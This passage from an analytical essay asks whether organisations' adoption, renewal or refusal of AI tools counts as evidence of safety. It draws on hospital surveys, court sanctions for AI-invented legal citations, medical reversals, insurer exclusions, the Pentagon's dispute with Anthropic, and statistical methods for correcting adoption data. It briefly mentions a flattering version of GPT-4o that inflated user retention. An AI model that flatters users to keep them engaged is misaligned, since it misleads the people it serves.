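In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations running 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a replacement. Some of those that kept the original may have had local evidence that it worked for them, or may have lacked the staff to tune and test a new model. Their continued use can hardly count as a hundred independent findings that the original was safe.

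### How many hospitals test on their own patients

A hospital's decision to keep a predictive model would be better evidence if the hospital had tested it. Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals to examine how many had done so. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, these evaluations used the health systems' own data.

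*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the federal government's analysis of the same survey, reports that 80% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 63% had evaluated all or most. Nong's 61% is below the first figure but close to the second, so the two teams may have used different thresholds. By 2024 the government's figures had risen to 82% and 71%, and the corresponding figures for bias were 74% and 57%.

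The answers came from hospital managers, usually the head of IT, and only about half of the hospitals replied. The survey also doesn't record how good the tests were or whether any hospital dropped a model that failed. Perhaps most importantly, 15% of the hospitals in 2024 didn't know whether they had evaluated their models for accuracy.

Hospitals with high profit margins and those that had built their own models were more likely to test the models they used. A small rural hospital that buys a ready-made model is less likely to test it, although its patients may differ more from those whose data the developer used. Adoption also depends heavily on who supplies a hospital's records system. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market leader's system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Many hospitals seem to use what comes with their records software, and if they haven't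 tested it, their adoption adds little evidence about safety.

Newer tools have spread even faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024, when another 25% planned to start within a year. Richwine and colleagues think this pace probably makes it harder for hospitals to establish good practices and oversight.

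### Invented citations and personal liability

Accountability should work well for lawyers, because they sign what they file, judges can punish them by name, and anyone can look up a citation. In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter others, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he calls that expectation naive.

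The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, which sells legal software. Of the October total, 1,492 were in the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

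The penalties vary a lot. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered them to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of their motion (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers and spared a third who had received the filing at the last minute (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A New York judge ended one case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

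Small penalties may not be enough to make checking worthwhile for a careless lawyer. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and someone notices half of those. If the penalty is $3,000, skipping the check costs 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75 on average, which is less than the $300 check. A $39,000 penalty raises that average to $975. Getting caught also damages the lawyer's reputation, which probably matters more than the fine to most lawyers.

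Liability clearly doesn't stop all careless use, but the database can't show how much it helps. Charlotin states that it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. The 1,492 cases would be a rate of 1.5% if Americans had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents, but 0.015% if they had filed ten million. The growth in cases could reflect more use of AI, better detection or more carelessness. Some of the cases also involve people who represented themselves and so were not acting as accountable professionals.

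To measure the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare error rates between lawyers who face penalties and similar lawyers who don't. The records do show that hundreds of people used AI carelessly even when the errors were easy to catch and appeared under their own names. Errors in how AI describes a real case are harder to spot, and legal research software makes mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that look up documents before they answer. Those tools have probably improved since.

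These mistakes also harm others. A New York judge quoted by AFP pointed out that invented cases waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, and can damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on fake opinions. Charlotin told the agency that some of the lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A lawyer who wins may well keep using the tool in the same way.

### When established medical practice fails a trial

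Medicine has a longer record of professionals adopting things that turned out not to work. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials and identified 396 medical reversals, meaning practices already in use that a randomized trial found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

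National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg veins after a stroke, and the idea made sense. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. But 5% of the patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. A doctor on a stroke ward could hardly have learned from experience that the stockings made little difference to the risk of clots, because about nine in ten patients had no clot with or without them.

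Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% were reversals. The headline figure of 13% is lower because it is a share of all the trials, including those of new treatments, which can't reverse anything.

Researchers are more likely to run a trial of an established medical practice when they already doubt it, so the trials don't show that a quarter of all such practices don't work. Suppose a tenth of all practices are doubtful, and that 40% of the doubtful ones and 8% of the rest would fail a trial. If researchers divide their trials equally between the two groups, 24% of the trials will be reversals, even though only about 11% of all practices would fail.

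The choice of journals also matters, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues used three of the most prestigious, whose editors may favour surprising results. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals, or 13%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' larger study counted practices as established if they appeared in guidelines or if doctors used them outside trials, even if few did. Later or broader reviews confirmed 53% of its reversals and were inconclusive for 28%, and the rest had no such review. Its list also counts trials more than practices, since two of the 20 featured examples concern the same kind of heart surgery.

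A failed trial doesn't necessarily mean that a practice is dangerous. Many of these practices were merely useless, and a trial can miss a small benefit. But the study is strong evidence against treating professional use as proof, because in hundreds of cases doctors who were responsible for their patients had adopted a practice that a fair comparison didn't support.

### What insurers' refusals reveal

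Continued use is weak evidence of safety, so an evaluator might hope to learn more from those who refuse. Liability insurers seem especially promising because they bear part of the financial cost of harm to outsiders and see claims from many firms.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Because these exclusions are optional, their introduction doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

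An insurer may refuse a risk because it is high, because it is hard to estimate, or because many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a year with the fault would cost $1 billion. A sensible insurer might accept the first business and refuse the second, even though each customer faces the same risk in both.

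The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to price or spread. A fault that affects a thousand firms at once is also a safety problem for society. But a blanket exclusion applies to the best and worst systems alike, so it doesn't show which of them is safer. Evaluators would learn much more from an insurer that tested individual systems and charged a different premium for each. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures, and they may exclude AI from general policies partly to move customers to it.

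### The Pentagon's refusal of Claude

The most prominent refusal of 2026 is even harder to interpret as a safety label. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Defense Department, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology from the court's opinion.

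The courts have disagreed about the decision. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

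Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not ruled when Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) appeared the next day. The September decision lets the department keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

The department's stated worry was the vendor's control over the product, which is a legitimate concern for a buyer who needs a system to work in a war. It isn't evidence that Claude makes more dangerous mistakes than its rivals, so an evaluator would be wrong to record this as "a major customer found Claude unsafe". The department had wanted to use Claude more freely, which suggests it found the model useful. The quarrel was over contract terms, and the two courts differed on whether the punishment was lawful.

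Anthropic's own refusal is a different sort of evidence, because a vendor knows its product well and gives up revenue when it turns down a customer. The company's unwillingness to permit autonomous weapons could reflect doubts about how reliably Claude would perform. But it could equally be a matter of principle, especially for surveillance, which people may oppose even if the software works perfectly.

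The order will also distort other adoption data. If a thousand defence contractors stop using Claude for their military work, their departures will look like a thousand separate judgments against it, but all of them will result from one decision. The contractors' later purchases of rival models will be equally poor evidence that the rivals are safer.

### Withdrawals after an incident

Some refusals give information about safety. If a firm uses a tool for a year and then drops it because of a leak, the firm has seen something that a committee couldn't have seen by watching a demonstration.

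Suppose 10% of firms with a dangerous tool notice an incident and drop the tool each year, compared with 1% of firms with a safe one. Such a withdrawal multiplies the odds that the tool is dangerous by ten, while a renewal multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. An evaluator would need about 24 independent renewals to offset one withdrawal. The weight of a withdrawal is the best argument for including adoption decisions in a safety evaluation, and it holds even though most harms go unnoticed.

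Adopters notice safety harms late. If people notice one harm in ten, the first one they notice is, on average, the tenth that has happened. If a thousand firms use a system instead of one, someone will notice a harm sooner, but about nine others will still have happened before it.

Professionals can also be slow to act on evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors resist giving up ineffective practices and do so slowly. Their paper mentions bevacizumab, a cancer drug that cost $88,000 per patient per year. American regulators approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew their approval in 2011, after later evidence showed that it didn't help these patients live longer.

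Evaluators can use a withdrawal as a safety label only if they know the reason for it. A hospital's decision to replace the original sepsis model is evidence about the model's safety if it followed testing, but not if it was part of a routine software upgrade. A law firm that leaves a vendor after a leak may keep the reason quiet to avoid alarming its own clients. In the vendor's records, it would then look the same as a firm that left to save money.

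## Ways to correct adoption data

Finding out why a firm left its vendor makes that one record more informative. Evaluators can also correct or collect data on many adoption decisions at once, but each method depends on assumptions that may not hold.

### Correcting for known error rates

If firms adopt 60% of the AI tools they consider, the share of good tools could be higher or lower than 60%, because firms turn down some good tools and adopt some bad ones. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out a correction.

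Let θ be the share of tools that are good and a the share that firms adopt. Sensitivity, s, is the share of good tools that firms adopt, and specificity, c, is the share of bad tools that they reject. Firms adopt some good tools and some bad ones, so

a = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the earlier example, firms adopted 80% of good tools and 40% of bad ones, so s = 0.8 and c = 0.6. With a = 0.6, the formula gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so half of the tools are good.

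The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the gap between the adoption rates of good and bad tools. When the gap is small, slight errors in the inputs cause large errors in the answer. The table compares a market where firms adopt 40% of bad tools with one where discounts lead them to adopt 70%. In both markets, half of the tools are good, and firms adopt 80% of the good ones.

| | Firms adopt 40% of bad tools | Firms adopt 70% of bad tools |
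|---|---|---|
| s + c − 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of all tools adopted (a) | 60% | 75% |
| Estimated share of good tools, correct inputs | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate if a is 2 points too high | 55% | 70% |
| Estimate if c is 5 points too high | 56% | 67% |
| Estimate if c is 5 points too low | 43% | 0% |

Errors of this size are normal, because an evaluator who estimates c from 50 bad tools will typically be off by six or seven percentage points. If J is zero, the formula gives no estimate.

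The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, which is a useful warning that either the assumed rates must be wrong or the sample is unusual. For example, if firms with these error rates (s = 0.8, c = 0.6) adopted only 30% of tools, the formula would give −25%, because such firms would adopt 40% even if every tool were bad. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, includes the same warning about estimates below zero or above one.

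Error rates also may not carry over from one product to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applied the correction to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. There, a comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently ranked the weaker one first. An evaluator who measured how well firms choose drafting tools should therefore be reluctant to apply the same error rates to research tools, whose salespeople may be more persuasive.

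The method suits single outputs better than whole products. The law firm's associates kept 70% of the clauses their tool suggested. If a partner reads a random sample and finds that they kept 80% of the good clauses and rejected 60% of the bad ones, the share of suggested clauses that were good is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.6 − 1) = 75%. The sample has to include both kept and rejected clauses, unlike the review of drug alerts, which covered only overrides. For whole products, the evaluator would first need a set of tools already known to be good or bad, which few fields have.

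### Encouraging use at random

Correcting for error rates doesn't show how much a tool helps, because the people who choose it differ from those who don't. A trial that assigns people to work with or without AI would remove this problem, but METR found that many developers now refuse to take part in one. A small share of users can also account for most of the usage. In one emergency department, the most active tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with an AI scribe, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

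An encouragement design leaves everyone free to choose and randomises only a nudge. For example, a firm has 200 lawyers who may all use a drafting tool, and it sends a random half of them a reminder with an offer of help. Of those who get the reminder, 60% use the tool, compared with 40% of the others. Their contracts take 96 minutes on average, compared with 100. Then

effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use = −4 / 0.2 = −20 minutes.

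This extends the offered-versus-used calculation for the UCLA trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* to a case where the control group can use the tool too. The 20 minutes is an average for the lawyers who used the tool because of the reminder, so the firm learns nothing about the 40% who would have used it anyway. The firm can use this average to decide whether to encourage more people to use the tool, but not to estimate the tool's total value.

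The calculation assumes that the reminder affects drafting time only by changing who uses the tool, and that it discourages nobody from using it. If lawyers also learned a faster way to find templates through the offer of help, and this saved one minute per contract, the tool would account for only three of the four minutes and its true effect would be 15 minutes. Such errors are larger when the reminder has less effect on use. If it had raised use by only five points, the same one minute would have shifted the estimate by 20 minutes.

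*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this logic at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave a random half of 5,940 customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. About 18% of those with access never used it, and 6% used it in every chat.

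Agents with lower past ratings and slower chats used the assistant more, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have made the assistant look worse than it was. In many other settings, the same comparison would make AI look better than it is, because higher-skilled and higher-paid workers are its main users, as Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*. Randomly assigning access and comparing workers who were given it with those who weren't avoids both biases.

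Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 8.2% and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Agents used the assistant in about 29% of chats on an average day, so the effect of use on ratings was roughly 0.042/0.29, or 0.15 points. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not detectably change. Ni and colleagues found no significant effect on agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports the assumption that access mattered only through use.

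The results also give some support to using adoption decisions as labels. Quality fell among the fifth of agents with the best past ratings, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. These agents had used the assistant less and were more sceptical of it, so their reluctance was fairly well judged.

Use of an AI system can rise without improving results. Gallegos (2026) reports in *Guidance Over Adoption* that encouraging economics students in Chile to try a course assistant raised reported use before the midterm exam but did not improve their results. Before the final, a randomly chosen group got guidance on using it as a tutor, and their exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

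A random default is a particularly easy nudge to set up. A hospital could set its scribe to start automatically for a random half of its doctors and let anyone change the setting with one click. If 70% use it when it starts automatically and 40% use it when it doesn't, about 40% of doctors want the scribe enough to switch it on, and 30% dislike it enough to switch it off. The other 30% go along with whatever the hospital chose, so their use is hardly evidence of what they think of the scribe. Ordinary usage logs would mix them with the 40% who want it.

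### Paying people to give a tool up

METR's developers gave evidence of how much they value AI when they turned down paid work without it. Economists can collect similar evidence by offering people money to give up a product and varying the sum at random. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, offering each person a single sum between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each price forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

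Collis gives these figures from an earlier survey in his slides:

| Offer for one month without AI | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would keep AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Connecting the points with straight lines and measuring the area under them up to $400 gives $98 a month per user. About half of that comes from amounts between $150 and $400, although 44% of users would have given up AI for a dollar. Multiplying by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives $97 billion for 2024, the figure Collis and Brynjolfsson published in the Wall Street Journal. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison of that figure with the roughly $7 billion in American revenue of four leading AI companies.

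By March 2026, the average value users placed on AI had risen to $124.50 a month and the total to $172 billion a year, but the median user would still have given it up for about $11 a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion a year in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

These answers were hypothetical, since nobody received money or lost access. They also depend on what people believe they would lose, so a developer who wrongly thinks AI makes them faster will ask for too much money to give it up. The amount an associate asks for leaves out what the tool does for the firm and its clients.

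The survey can't rank products either, because it asked about giving up all AI tools together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools. To rank them, an evaluator would have to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up one tool and keep the rest. A lawyer who would want $300 to go without any AI for a month might accept $5 to switch from one model to another.

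### Products that people wish nobody had

People in a payment experiment can place a high value on a product that leaves them worse off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,000 American college students. Those on TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access. But they would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for four weeks for everyone on their campus, themselves included. The most common reason they gave for using it anyway was fear of missing out.

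The two answers are consistent because they compare different situations. The $55 is the gap between having TikTok and being the only one without it, while the $24 is the gap between nobody having it and everybody having it. Taken at face value, these amounts imply that a student without TikTok is $79 worse off when everyone else has it than when nobody does. A standard payment experiment counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of the product.

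In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60. A computer then drew a random sum. Parents whose figure was higher than the sum got the subscription, and the others got the sum in cash. Parents did best by answering honestly, because those who exaggerated could get the subscription when they would have preferred the cash.

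The average amount parents were willing to pay rose by $1.83 for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI, and by over 60% in total as that share went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also learned of a field experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI later did worse in maths. Their beliefs about AI's effect on skills became much more negative, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. However, 57% of these parents supported a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the rest.

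The parents seem to have bought AI because they were afraid their children would fall behind, so their purchases were poor evidence that they thought it was good for their children. This was probably not an informational cascade, since parents in follow-up experiments did not think better of AI when more teenagers used it.

An evaluator can test for such a trap by asking a firm how much money it would want to give up a tool alone, and how much if all its rivals gave it up too. If the second figure is much lower, competition explains much of the demand. But a law firm's preference for a world without the tool wouldn't prove that the tool does harm. The firm might object because it bills fewer hours, while its clients might be glad to pay less.

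### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide a purchase. For example, a dispute over an indemnity clause may begin six years after an associate drafted it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures, called surrogates, to predict the late outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. In older records, the evaluator estimates how early measures predict the late outcome. In a new experiment, the evaluator measures how the tool changes the early measures. For example, a firm's old files might show that each extra correction by a partner goes with four more disputes per 1,000 contracts, and each extra round of negotiation with two more. In a trial, the drafting tool cuts corrections by 0.5 per contract but adds 0.25 rounds of negotiation. The predicted effect is

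4 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.25 = −1.5 disputes per 1,000 contracts.

The prediction is correct if three assumptions hold. The firm must have compared similar groups in the trial, which random assignment ensures. The tool must affect disputes only through corrections and rounds of negotiation. Those measures must predict disputes as well for the new contracts as they did for the old ones.

Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how a prediction from an early measure can fail. Clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, because people who click are interested in the product. Clickbait brings many clicks but no extra interest, so a prediction from clicks alone would be far too high. Predictions based on partners' corrections could fail in the same way if the drafting tool's clauses became more polished but no sounder, and partners corrected fewer of them. Retention has this weakness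 when it is the only early measure, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Adding measures that are harder to inflate, such as a specialist's review of a few clauses, usually reduces the error.

Researchers can't check all of the method's assumptions with the data it uses. Athey and colleagues therefore tested it on a job training programme in California whose long-run results they already knew. They set aside those results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. With six quarters of data, they came close to the true effect over nine years. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests. Building one for AI will be slow, because models change within months and a surrogate that worked for one generation may fail for the next.

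### A health system that tested while it rolled out

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, tested an AI scribe from the company Abridge while introducing it. Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe the trial in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, starting at a randomly assigned time. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), 66 clinicians got access in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial.

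For the first six weeks, the researchers could compare the first group with the other two, and for the next six, the first two groups with the third. The trial ran from August 2024 to March 2025, so a before-and-after comparison could have mixed the scribe's effect with that of a busy winter. A hospital that can't train everyone at once has to stagger its rollout anyway, so choosing the order at random adds little work.

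Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores on a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which did not count as a meaningful improvement. Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that documentation time fell by 30 minutes, which is closer to the less robust figure for work outside working hours than to the 22 minutes for notes.

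The design has limits. From week 13 everyone had the scribe, so the researchers had no comparison group for measuring later effects. When clinicians filled in the surveys, they knew whether they had the scribe. They also had to be willing to use it to take part, so the results may not apply to reluctant colleagues.

UW Health kept monitoring the scribe after it was in use, partly because the vendor can change the software without notice. Its team tested every two weeks for sudden changes in measures such as time spent on notes. Monitoring had already proved useful before the trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut diagnosis coding accuracy from 79% to 35%, until the team redesigned the template and retrained users. An evaluator who had only usage counts could have missed the problem, because they don't measure accuracy.

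About 800 clinicians now use the scribe. UW Health ran a fair comparison trial before expanding its use, so the expansion is better evidence than most adoption decisions for an outsider who knows nothing else about the scribe. Someone who has already read the trial would count much of the same evidence twice by also counting the expansion.

### What to record beside each decision

Most organisations won't run a trial for every tool, but they can record a few facts when they adopt, renew, refuse or drop one. The right-hand column lists these facts for UW Health, taken mainly from Afshar and Baumann's slides.

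| What to record | UW Health's AI scribe |
|---|---|
| Who chose the tool, and whether its users could refuse it | UW Health bought it. Clinicians in the trial had volunteered and could leave it off. |
| Who paid, and who gains financially | UW Health paid for the licences, and the vendor gave the trial no money. Spending on virtual scribes, who take notes remotely, has since fallen by $4.4 million. |
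| Which alternatives the chooser tried | Clinicians had typed their notes, used templates or dictation, or worked with scribes. The trial did not include a rival AI scribe. |
| What leaving would cost | Only 35 clinicians still have virtual scribes, down from 250, so UW Health might have to hire many again. Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving without the AI scribe. |
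| Who else could be harmed, and whether the chooser would find out | Patients, if their notes contain errors, and whoever pays if bills are too high. UW Health has checked samples of notes for accuracy and coding. |
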